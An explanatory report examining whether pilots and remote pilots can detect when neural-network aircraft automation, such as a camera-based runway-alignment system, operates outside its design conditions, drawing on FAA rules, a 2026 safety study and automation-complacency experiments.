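# Can human crews notice when an autonomous aircraft is outside the conditions it was designed for?

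## What "outside the assumed conditions" means, and what the crew is expected to notice

Automation on an aircraft has been shown to be safe only under the conditions its designers assumed when they built and tested it. This limit applies to ordinary autopilots, and even more to neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Safety arguments for these systems often assume that a person will notice when those conditions no longer hold, and will take over. That person may be a pilot on board or a *remote pilot*, who flies or supervises an uncrewed aircraft from the ground. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA, described safety assurance as "currently relying upon authority transfer from an autonomous function to a human".

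Suppose engineers train a landing system's neural network on daylight pictures of runways, and an operator then uses the system at night. The camera and computer still work, and the network gives the aircraft's position as promptly as it did by day, but the position may be wrong. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar network that helps steer an aircraft after touchdown. A version trained only on afternoon images had a squared error about 21 times as large at night as in the afternoon. A pilot in the cockpit can see that it is dark, but may not know that darkness matters to this particular system.

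### Foreseen conditions and listed conditions

The Overarching Properties are a short set of criteria for approving aircraft systems, and they make unusually clear what a safety claim covers. They grew out of a December 2015 workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Holloway (2019) set them out for NASA in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, cautioning that the document was not official guidance. *Intent* means that the written requirements correctly and completely capture what stakeholders need from the system. *Correctness* means that the finished system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect on safety. A product with all three properties should deserve approval, although Holloway treats this as an assumption that nobody has yet conclusively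 demonstrated.

Only the statement of correctness mentions conditions. *Foreseeable operating conditions* are the external and internal conditions in which people use the system, "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions". Correctness therefore covers any abnormal condition that somebody thought of, and a system that works in calm air but not in a known kind of turbulence is not correct. Holloway explains that the word "known" makes an exception for circumstances that neither the developers nor the regulators were aware of. Engineers can therefore demonstrate correctness in full without showing anything about a circumstance nobody thought of. Intent does not cover such circumstances either, because people cannot ask for a particular behavior in a situation they have not imagined. Under the Overarching Properties, an applicant has to state, but not justify, the assumption that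 these people know enough to express what they need.

Holloway warns against dismissing every condition that seems extremely improbable, and also against requiring developers to consider everything anyone could imagine. Holloway thinks history suggests that underestimating the range of conditions is the greater danger, so the definition has no qualifier such as "reasonably expected to occur". Holloway relies on established practice to set sensible limits.

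Established practice defines the assumed conditions fairly narrowly. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for airliners, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider the external conditions an airplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and precipitation, but only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent. An older version of the underlying rule, the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), required equipment to work "under any foreseeable operating condition", while the current version refers to "airplane operating and environmental conditions".

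The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a different idea, the *operational design domain* (ODD), which came from the car industry. An ODD lists the conditions under which a machine-learning component should work as its designers intend. For a self-driving car, these may be restrictions on weather, place and time of day. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), EASA's definition is similar but covers any AI-based system and the learning components inside it. An ODD specifies permitted ranges for parameters such as altitude or speed, and the relations between parameters, such as how a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

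*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) connects the two ideas. In its method, engineers start from all the foreseeable operating conditions of the whole product and assign a portion of them to each part of the system. A learning component's portion is its operational design domain (ODD), which can be narrower than the aircraft's own limits. In one example, a takeoff function has to work at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded takeoffs from below sea level to train the network on, so the engineers restrict it to sea level and higher. A crew taking off from an airfield below sea level would then be within the aircraft's limits but outside the network's, and nothing in the view from the cockpit would show this.

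A listed domain helps a crew because an instructor can teach its limits, a flight manual can state them, and a designer can show them on a display or connect them to an alarm. If the list excludes night, for example, pilots can learn not to use the system at night. A condition that nobody foresaw has no alert, checklist or training, so the crew has to notice without any prompt something that the designers and the regulator missed.

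Longer lists help only up to a point. Christensen and colleagues describe ODDs as approximations that are often incomplete. The range of a single parameter can be obvious, they argue, but the relations between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather. Case studies support this. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, mention a neural-network detection system whose ODD was difficult to specify, and a battery monitor whose data were not representative enough for its developers to demonstrate intent and correctness fully. Paul and colleagues expect the foreseeable operating conditions of a neural-network component to be "unbounded" for most practical purposes. Conditions can therefore satisfy every item on the list and still be unforeseen, because they differ in some respect that the list omits.

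### Three kinds of departure

Here, a *departure* (not a takeoff) is any moment when the aircraft or its inputs are outside the conditions its designers assumed. What a person can see varies greatly from one departure to another.

People can see darkness, fog, ice and heavy rain directly, and a pilot looking through a windscreen may judge them better than the automation does. Software can also screen for them if the list of conditions includes the right parameter and a sensor measures it. Kaakai and colleagues call data points outside the ODD *outliers*. But a pilot can't see the limits themselves by looking outside. For example, the view through the windscreen doesn't show that a network was never trained on runways at night. Some limits, such as dusk, also have no sharp boundary, so even a pilot who knows the rule has to decide when it begins to apply. A remote pilot depends on cameras,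 instruments and reports to make all of these judgments.

An aircraft can be flying normally in perfect weather when one of its instruments sends a false value. A simple range check will reject an absurd value, but a false value that looks normal is harder to catch. The nearest category in Kaakai and colleagues is the *inlier*, a point that an error in handling the data has moved into the permitted range. In their example, a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, and a takeoff network accepts the figure as a legitimate takeoff altitude and responds wrongly. A person who looks only at that reading cannot spot the error, because 2,000 feet is a plausible altitude. They have to compare it with a second instrument, the view outside or the feel of the aircraft. Kaakai and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for machines, which is to cross-check against dissimilar inputs.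 Whether a human crew catches a corrupted input therefore depends on having something independent to compare it with and a reason to compare.

The hardest departure for a person to notice is an input that looks ordinary but is unlike the data the network learned from. Engineers call an input *out-of-distribution* when it is so unlike the training data that nobody can rely on the network's output. A night scene is also out-of-distribution for a network trained on daytime scenes, but a person can at least see that it is dark. Kaakai and colleagues use the term *novelty* for data that is inside the ODD as written but would have been outside it if the designers had listed one more parameter. In their example, the ODD lists only altitude and speed. A reading of 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3 (three-tenths of the speed of sound) is well within limits, but on a day warmer than those in the training data,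 the network gives the response that would be right for a slower aircraft, because the designers did not list air temperature.

Such data may escape monitoring in flight because, as Kaakai and colleagues explain, engineers would have put the missing feature on the list if they had known how to detect it during operation. Sometimes the effect can be detected even though the cause cannot, as when the output leaves its permitted range. Paul and colleagues point out that an input can be normal by every available test and still produce a wrong answer, simply because it was absent from the network's training data. A human looking at that input would see an ordinary runway. The first perceptible sign is likely to be the aircraft's behavior, perhaps a drift away from the centerline, which leaves less time to correct the error.

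### Detecting, diagnosing and responding

"Noticing" covers several tasks, which the FAA separates when it tells manufacturers to examine their assumptions about a crew's ability to "detect, diagnose, and respond appropriately to the failure". *Detection* is noticing that something is wrong, *diagnosis* is working out what it is, and *response* is acting on it in time. A pilot who feels the aircraft drift and blames the wind has detected the problem but misdiagnosed it. Another may diagnose the problem correctly but have only two seconds to respond before the aircraft reaches the runway edge. When the day-trained system operates at night, the crew can easily see that it is dark, but it is harder to recognize that the darkness matters to the system.

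Judging whether it was reasonable to rely on a crew in a given case requires knowing which assumption failed, what a human could have perceived, who was in a position to notice, how long they had and what they did notice. These facts help distinguish cases where the crew missed a visible sign for several minutes from cases where there was no sign to see.

For any watcher, human or machine, reporting a real problem is a *hit*, failing to report one is a *miss*, and reporting a problem that does not exist is a *false alarm*. A watcher that reports more readily will miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms. When real problems are rare, false alarms can far outnumber hits. Suppose a dangerous departure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and a warning system catches every one but also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Pilots would then get a hundred false alarms for each real one,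 and would have good reason to doubt the next. The FAA asks designers to keep both errors low, to assess the effect of nuisance alerts, and to make every indication "timely, obvious, clear, and unambiguous". Without an alert, the pilot faces the same tradeoff alone, because taking over at every doubt makes the automation useless and waiting for certainty may leave no time to act.

Two well-known weaknesses of human supervision appear when automation usually works. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. By this definition, a pilot who seldom checks a system that hardly ever fails may be dividing attention sensibly. An *omission error* is failing to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. Every *silent failure*, a failure or loss of reliability that triggers no alert, creates an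 opportunity for an omission error. An unforeseen departure from the assumed conditions will normally be silent, unless it sets off an alarm installed for another purpose.

### How the airliner rules count on the crew

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the central rule on system safety for large passenger and cargo airplanes in the United States. The FAA published amendments to these airworthiness standards in *System Safety Assessments* on August 27, 2024. Three days later it issued *System Design and Analysis*, the advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply. The principle is that the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be.

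| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to work accurately, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
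| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

A frequency of one in a billion means that nobody expects the event to happen during the operating life of all airplanes of a type. The FAA does not accept this figure as sufficient by itself. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however low the failure's calculated probability, and it uses the calculations to supplement, not replace, engineering judgment.

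This scale suits broken parts better than departures from the assumed conditions. The circular defines a *failure* as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an *error* as a mistake in requirements or design. Manufacturers cannot test every possible state of a complex system, so the FAA expects them to find errors through disciplined development. The day-trained landing system has no broken part at night. If its makers overlooked night landings, they made an error in the requirements, and calculating how often components break would not reveal it. The FAA's design principles include safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". A margin can protect against a gust stronger than anyone predicted, but it is less clear what margin would protect an aircraft from a wrong position estimate reported with high confidence.

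A manufacturer may count the crew's ability to recognize a failure and limit its effects as a reason to put the failure in a less severe class, though the FAA adds that crew action should not replace sound design. To do this, the manufacturer has to verify that the indication appears in the circumstances that could arise, that crews will recognize it, and that the necessary action can reasonably be expected to succeed in the time available. The action may not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks. The manufacturer must also consider what happens if the crew acts late or does nothing. If the result would be severe, the rule's alerting requirements apply, and a warning has to come while the airplane and the crew can still prevent the worst outcome.

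A simplified calculation, which is not the FAA's, shows how much can depend on this credit. Suppose a failure would destroy the airplane if nobody acted, but would be only major if the crew acted correctly. Full credit for the crew raises the failure's permitted frequency from once in a billion flight hours to once in 100,000, a factor of 10,000. The rate of catastrophes would then stay at one in a billion flight hours only if crews failed no more than once in every 10,000 occurrences.

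Nobody has to show that they meet such a figure. The FAA states twice in its current circular that it considers numerical estimates of the probability of crew error not feasible at present. Manufacturers instead consult engineers, pilots and human factors specialists, and in complex situations may need to confirm their judgment in a simulator or in flight. If the indications seem recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer can assume in its analysis that the crew carries out the corrective action satisfactorily. If the crew cannot manage the action, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. There is a fair case for this approach, since an invented error rate would look more exact than the evidence behind it. But it means that once specialists judge that crews can act, the analysis assumes that they will. The aviation industry has continued to work on predicting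 crew error, and in December 2024 a working group of manufacturers submitted a report on the subject, GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators.

All of these checks depend on somebody having identified the failure. Specialists can examine an alert and test in a simulator whether pilots respond to it, but if nobody has imagined a particular departure from the assumed conditions, there is no alert to examine and no scenario to run. The crew would have to rely on the behavior of the airplane itself, which the FAA accepts as a source of information. For instance, the buffeting of an airplane near a stall can take the place of a warning. But that rule is for airliners with pilots on board, and the circular uses "ground crew" to mean the people who handle and service the airplane on the ground, not remote pilots. A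 remote pilot at a console cannot feel the buffet.

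## A neural network that steers an aircraft after landing: the FAA-sponsored study of 2026

The runway-alignment study by Paul and colleagues follows one neural network from its training pictures to a safety argument based on the Overarching Properties, so readers can see where that argument would depend on a human. Engineers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova wrote the study with FAA sponsorship, but its conclusions are not FAA policy. The hypothetical system would align the aircraft's nose with the runway centerline after touchdown, while the aircraft slows to a stop. It might assist a healthy crew or help land an aircraft whose pilots were incapacitated, as the pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522 were in 2005.

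Aviation engineers grade software by the harm its failure could do. The team's previous example was level D, for failures with minor consequences. For this example they assumed level A, the strictest grade, because they judged that a steering failure just after landing could be catastrophic.

### Three cameras and three networks

Cameras on the nose and each wing feed three separate channels. In each channel, an input filter blocks any picture that is too unlike the training data. A small neural network then uses each picture that passes to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centerline and its heading angle, which is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the centerline. A flight management computer receives all three pairs of estimates, decides on a correction and sends it to the autopilot.

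The pictures came from the public *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). They show a single runway at Grant County International Airport in a flight simulator, taken once a second by a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B. The test results therefore apply only to the right-wing view, and networks for the nose and left-wing views would need pictures taken from those positions.

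*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) introduced the method of preparing the pictures. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to gray, and shrinks it to a grid of 8 by 16 cells. Each cell holds the average of the 16 brightest pixels in its part of the picture, which keeps the painted lines visible. The software then shifts the values so every picture has the same average brightness. The network receives only these 128 values.

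### Test results by day and by night

Paul and colleagues compared five versions of the network. They trained four on about 45,000 pictures each, with each set taken in one kind of light, and the fifth on all 179,327 pictures. They then tested each version on pictures from every condition. The table gives the loss, a measure of error in which zero is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
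|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The loss adds the average squared errors of the two estimates. A picture for which the network misjudged the position by 3 meters and the heading by 2 degrees would contribute 9 plus 4, or 13. The study gives no units, but Julian and colleagues' network worked in meters and degrees. If the same units apply here and the two estimates contributed equally to the loss, the afternoon-trained network was typically wrong by about 1.3 meters and 1.3 degrees in the afternoon, and about 5.9 meters and 5.9 degrees at night. Julian and colleagues counted an aircraft as lost once it was 10 meters from the centerline.

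An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. A network that was perfect on 24 pictures and 20 degrees out on the twenty-fifth would score 16, about the same as one that was moderately wrong on every picture. The two would be very different to supervise, because the first would look faultless until it suddenly failed.

The night-trained network performed badly by day, with losses between 58 and 71, although the runway is far easier to see in daylight. A pilot would find a clear morning the easiest of these conditions, so a pilot's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to when this network will perform badly.

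The study bases its safety argument on the network trained on all conditions. That network did better at night than the night specialist, but its loss at night was still four to six times its loss by day. Because its training included night scenes, a filter that compares pictures with the training data is unlikely to block them, even though the network's estimates are much worse at night.

### Errors that the network cannot catch

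Paul and colleagues note that no such network is completely accurate, so an unfamiliar picture may pass the filter and produce a wrong estimate. They call this acceptable behavior for a neural network but still class it as a failure condition, because it can lead to a catastrophe.

To recognize the error, a channel would need independent information about where the aircraft is. It has only the picture and what the network learned in training, which together produced the wrong estimate. Better training helps only with problems that somebody has identified, so the study's requirement for the training data covers only "known" variations.

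Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, an earlier network for the same task, provides an example of such an error. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran it more than 4,000 times in a simulator, in daylight and in varied weather. They started the aircraft up to 8 meters from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. It left the runway in 9.1 percent of the runs. When the researchers repeated the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met its requirement every time, so the failures came from the estimates, not the steering.

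Some causes, such as dim light in the early morning, were easy to understand. Poor performance on clear afternoons was more puzzling, because the runway was bright and the network did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it through the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared. A pilot on board would have had no reason to worry about a shadow on a sunny runway.

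Retraining the network on more varied pictures cut the share of runs that left the runway to 3.9 percent, and a more evenly spread selection of pictures cut it to 0.6 percent. That retrained network still failed where another runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings. Fremont and colleagues knew what to look for only after thousands of simulated runs, and a crew meeting the problem for the first time would not have had that experience.

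Darkness is an unreliable warning sign for a human supervisor. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a similar network on the same simulated runway and found starting positions from which the aircraft ran off the runway in the morning but stayed on it at night. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline, but at night the marking was too dim to cause this error. From other starting positions, the network lost the real centerline in the dark and the aircraft ran off the runway.

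### Three channels in the same darkness

Since a channel cannot catch its own error, Paul and colleagues have the flight management computer check for errors. It must announce a failure when the estimates from all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues call this use of redundancy a "simple notional example" and mention that other methods exist. They do not say how long a cycle lasts, or how far apart the estimates must be to count as disagreeing. This tolerance matters because three cameras in different places will never give identical estimates, so designers must balance missed failures against false alarms when they set it.

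The comparison helps when a problem affects only one channel. If dirt covers the left camera, the other two channels still agree and the computer can use their estimates. But read literally, the rule requires all three to differ before there is an alert. If two channels make the same mistake and the third is right, there is no alert, and a computer that followed the majority would discard the correct answer. An interruption also resets the count, so estimates that disagreed for nine cycles, agreed for one and disagreed again would not trigger an alert.

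Paul and colleagues do not examine what happens when a single cause makes all three channels wrong at once, so the argument here is an untested inference from their design and figures. Suppose engineers gave the three channels the morning, afternoon and overcast networks, hoping that different training would make their errors different. At night all three would be badly wrong, with losses of 103, 69 and 78. We cannot tell from these losses whether the three would be wrong in the same direction, because squaring an error removes its sign. The alert would work if the three estimates were far apart, but it would not go off if they were close together.

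There is some reason to expect the three networks' estimates to cluster. Training that minimizes squared error favors an average of the plausible answers when a picture contains little information. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from positions spread evenly across the runway, up to 11 meters either side of the centerline, with headings up to 30 degrees either way. The average of these positions and headings is an aircraft on the centerline, pointing straight ahead. Three networks trained this way could therefore all estimate that the aircraft is perfectly aligned when given images of a runway too dark to make out. Clustering is less certain for scenes unlike anything in the training data, where a network's output can be almost anything. The different camera positions might also make the estimates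 differ.

The chance that all three channels are wrong together depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If each channel were dangerously wrong on one landing in 1,000 and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on one landing in a billion. But if one error in ten came from a cause common to all the channels, they would be wrong together on about one landing in 10,000. A fourth channel of the same kind would not improve that figure.

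Safety engineers call this a common-mode error and usually address it by making redundant channels dissimilar, so that they work in different ways. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, studied a neural network that identifies lights and other devices plugged into an aircraft's electronics. They found that parts of the system needed a dissimilar backup when the network controlled emergency lighting. For runway alignment, a dissimilar channel might use satellite navigation or a radio beam, which darkness does not affect.

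A pilot looking through the windscreen is also a kind of dissimilar channel. Human eyes work poorly in the dark too, but a pilot can tell that it is night and can use runway lights, the motion of the aircraft and other instruments. The input filter may be unable to tell that it is night. In the study's design, the software prepares each picture before the filter receives it. If the software follows the method of Julian and colleagues, it removes the sky and gives a picture taken at midnight the same average brightness as one taken at noon. This removes the most obvious sign of night, though the filter might still detect it from the pattern of contrasts.

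### With and without a supervisor

Paul and colleagues consider two versions of the system, defined by EASA's levels of automation. At Level 2, a human supervises the autopilot and can override it. At Level 3B, no human is involved. They rate both versions at level A because a failure in either could be catastrophic, so the software must meet the same standard with or without a supervisor. They also don't count any crew action as a safeguard in their list of failure conditions.

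One question that shaped the researchers' argument was how to deal with a wrong estimate "if there is no human to supervise the system". They answered it with the three channels, but the requirement they wrote goes no further than an announcement. A pilot who hears it can take over the steering at Level 2, but nobody is there to do so at Level 3B. For that level, the researchers say only that the computer may be able to take "appropriate actions", which they don't specify.

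When a filter blocks a picture, the network in that channel produces no estimate. If all three filters block their pictures, the aircraft has no guidance from the cameras, which the study also ranks as catastrophic. A filter can therefore help a supervisor by making a silent failure obvious, but a person or another system still has to steer the aircraft.

If a network trained on daytime pictures steered an aircraft at night, a pilot on board would have two warning signs: the darkness and, later, the drift toward one edge. The study doesn't assign anyone to watch for either. It tested networks on pictures and involved no crews, so it provides no evidence about what people would notice. It is still possible to work out how long they would have to notice.

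### Eleven seconds to the runway edge

Suppose an aircraft is on the centerline of a runway 45 meters wide, moving at 60 meters per second (about 117 knots), and its nose points 2 degrees to one side. If all three channels report perfect alignment, the autopilot has nothing to correct and the aircraft continues in a straight line. The equation of motion that Katz and colleagues used gives the sideways movement:

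drift per second = speed × sine of the heading error = 60 × 0.035 = 2.1 meters

The edge is 22.5 meters away, so the aircraft reaches it in 10.7 seconds. If the channels disagree from the start, the ten-cycle rule delays the alert for part of that time. Paul and colleagues give no cycle rate, so the table shows two possibilities.

| Cycles per second | Delay before the alert | Drift by then | Time left |
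|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 20.9 meters | 0.7 seconds |
| 10 | 1 second | 2.1 meters | 9.7 seconds |

At one cycle a second, the alert would come too late to help. The margin would be even worse than the table shows, because the calculation follows the middle of the aircraft. If the outer wheels were 3 meters from the middle, they would leave the runway after 9.3 seconds, before the alert sounded. At ten cycles a second, a pilot would have a reasonable chance. With a heading error of 5 degrees, though, the aircraft would reach the edge in 4.3 seconds, so even at the faster rate the pilot would have only 3.3 seconds to respond after the alert.

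Julian and colleagues used one picture a second in their experiments, where the aircraft taxied at only 5 meters per second. At that speed, a 2-degree error takes about two minutes to carry the aircraft 22.5 meters sideways, and the aircraft drifts less than 2 meters during a ten-second delay. A monitoring rule that leaves plenty of time at taxiing speed can use up nearly all the available time just after touchdown, when the aircraft is moving faster.

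These figures assume constant speed and heading. With braking, the aircraft would take longer to reach the edge, about 14 seconds if it slowed by 2 meters per second every second. A crosswind, a burst tire, or a network that actively steered toward the edge could shorten the time.

When the three channels agree on a wrong answer, no alert sounds. The pilot then has the full 10.7 seconds in theory, but can make little use of the early part, because a drift of 2 meters after one second looks like ordinary wandering. A pilot who becomes suspicious at 6 meters has used about three seconds, and in the remaining time has to decide that the automation is at fault, take control and turn the aircraft back. With a remote pilot, the aircraft would drift another 2.1 meters for each second of delay in the video link.

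### How reliable the crew would have to be

The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophes makes it possible to estimate how seldom the crew could fail. If every departure that the crew misses destroys the aircraft, and every one that they catch ends safely, the calculation is a single division:

share the crew may miss = permitted rate of catastrophes ÷ rate of dangerous departures

If dangerous departures from the design conditions occur once in 100,000 flight hours, the crew can miss no more than one in 10,000 of them, the same limit as in the simplified calculation for airliners. The limit becomes proportionally stricter as the departure rate rises, and nobody knows that rate for this system.

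| Dangerous departures | Share the crew may miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million flight hours | 1 in 100 |

"Miss" here means any failure, including a correct diagnosis that comes too late. A working alert would ease the requirement. If comparing the channels caught nine out of ten departures, and crews handled all of those perfectly, departures without an alert would occur once in a million flight hours, and crews could miss one in 1,000 of them. If most dangerous departures misled all three channels in the same way, the alert would hardly change the acceptable miss rate.

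Showing that a crew met the standard of one in 10,000 would be very hard. By a common statistical rule, testers would have to stage about 30,000 departures from the design conditions, without the crew missing any, to be 95 percent confident that it met the standard. Pilots in such a program would also soon learn to expect trouble, unlike pilots on ordinary flights. Psychologists have used much smaller experiments to measure how often people miss automation failures, and their results can be compared with that standard.

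The calculation makes two other simplifications. It uses flight hours, although the system works for less than a minute per flight. If flights average two hours, one departure in 100,000 hours is one in 50,000 landings. It also assumes that the pilot is equally likely to miss a drift every time, but the darkness that misleads the network may also make the drift harder for the pilot to see.

### Questions the study leaves open

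Paul and colleagues end with a list of unsolved problems, several of which affect the crew directly. They ask how to define "off-nominality", the property that should make a filter reject a picture, for inputs as complex as runway scenes. Without a definition, nobody can say which abnormal pictures the filters would reject and which would be left for the crew to notice. They also ask how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents the conditions of use. A filter built on unrepresentative data will reject some ordinary scenes.

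They also ask how to measure the failure probability of a neural network, as engineers already do for conventional sensors. Without this number, a manufacturer cannot complete the crew calculation and say whether the supervisor can be allowed to miss one departure from the design conditions in 100 or only one in a million.

Finally, they ask for robust ways to detect a network's failures while it is operating. Engineers are developing runtime monitors to do this. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) apply such monitors to landing by camera. A monitor's speed matters as much as its accuracy. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) reports how many time steps pass between a change in the inputs and an alert.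 In one test on a standard set of small photographs, an existing method had not detected the change after 500 samples. At ten pictures a second, 500 samples would take 50 seconds, more than four times as long as the aircraft in the example needs to reach the edge of the runway.

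## Laboratory experiments on watching automation, from 1992 to 2026

The runway-alignment study involved no crews, but psychologists have spent decades measuring how often people miss automation failures. They give volunteers an automated aid that sometimes fails without an alert, and count how many failures the volunteers catch. Most volunteers were not pilots, and their tasks were much simpler than flying, but researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the reliability of the aid or the amount of other work.

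### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, reported what they believed was the first direct evidence that complacency harms performance. Twenty-four adults performed three tasks on one screen in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target in the center of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for temperature and pressure. Software did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

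Each gauge had a pointer that normally wavered around the middle of its scale. A malfunction shifted the pointer away from the middle. If the software caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault in four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the displaced pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant missed it too, the fault disappeared after ten seconds, which is about as long as the pilot in the runway example has to act before the aircraft reaches the edge.

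Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For some participants the software always caught 14 of them (87.5 percent), and for others it always caught nine (56.25 percent). For the rest it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

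In the first block, people whose software had constant reliability and those whose software varied in reliability did about equally well. In each of the 11 later blocks, the varying-reliability group caught significantly more of the malfunctions the software missed. After the fourth block, this group caught more than 80 percent of them, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, describes a later experiment with the same kinds of task. People who watched the engine gauges without automation caught 70 percent of the malfunctions, while people who supervised automation caught fewer than 40 percent.

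Participants whose software consistently caught 56.25 percent of faults did not do significantly better than those whose software caught 87.5 percent, though they had seven chances per block to discover that it was fallible instead of two. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference, but how rarely the software failed does not seem to explain the poor results. The researchers also found no sign that the more successful participants had neglected the joystick or the fuel. They borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it.

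For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off without restoring it, so that all the malfunctions fell to the participants. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved, but they still did not reach the level of the others. A short calculation shows why a weak supervisor can go unnoticed until such a breakdown:

share of faults caught = share the software catches + (share it misses × share of those the person catches)

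Suppose the software catches 87.5 percent of faults. A person who catches 40 percent of the rest raises the total to 92.5 percent, and one who catches 80 percent raises it to 97.5 percent, a difference of five percentage points. If the software stops working and each person's detection rate stays the same, the difference grows to 40 points. A good safety record for an aircraft and crew together is therefore weak evidence that the crew would notice a failure.

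People can miss this many faults even if they keep checking the gauges. Suppose each fault is visible for ten seconds, and a person checks at regular intervals and spots any fault present. Checking every 12.5 seconds will catch 80 percent of the faults, and checking every 25 seconds will catch 40 percent. Whether the person who checks every 25 seconds is complacent depends on how much attention the other tasks needed, and the researchers had told participants to put those tasks first. The experiment measured detections but not glances, so it cannot show whether people checked less often than they should have.

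*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also gives attention a central role. It treats complacency as overlapping with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it against other information. It attributes both to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. If that is right, choosing conscientious people will not be enough, because the situation can draw their attention elsewhere.

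### When watching is the only task

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), from the same laboratory, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had three tasks, after about 20 minutes they were again much worse at detecting failures if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. When the gauges were their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the reliability was constant or varied.

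This result is as important as the failures because it shows that people can see such faults and stay alert to them for half an hour. The other tasks caused the failures, so a safety argument that relies on a supervisor should state what else that person will be doing. However, the gauges were easy to read once somebody looked at them, so the result does not extend to an input that looks ordinary to a human.

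An earlier experiment for the FAA also gave fairly encouraging results. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), Thackray and Touchstone had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft for two hours. The students had to find pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, which meant comparing numbers across the screen. Half had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs but missed two, one early on and one near the end. Each pair stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds.

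The aid missed two pairs for each of the 20 students who used it. Those students found 35 of these 40 pairs (87.5 percent), and the students without an aid found 36 of the same 40 (90 percent). The detection rates were almost the same, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make people less watchful.

Students with the aid took an average of 28 seconds to find the first pair it missed, twice as long as students without it. By the end of the session the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the aid pointed out a pair, students located it and responded in under seven seconds on average, and they did not slow down over the two hours. People can thus eventually catch nearly all of an aid's failures but still be too slow for a task such as steering after landing.

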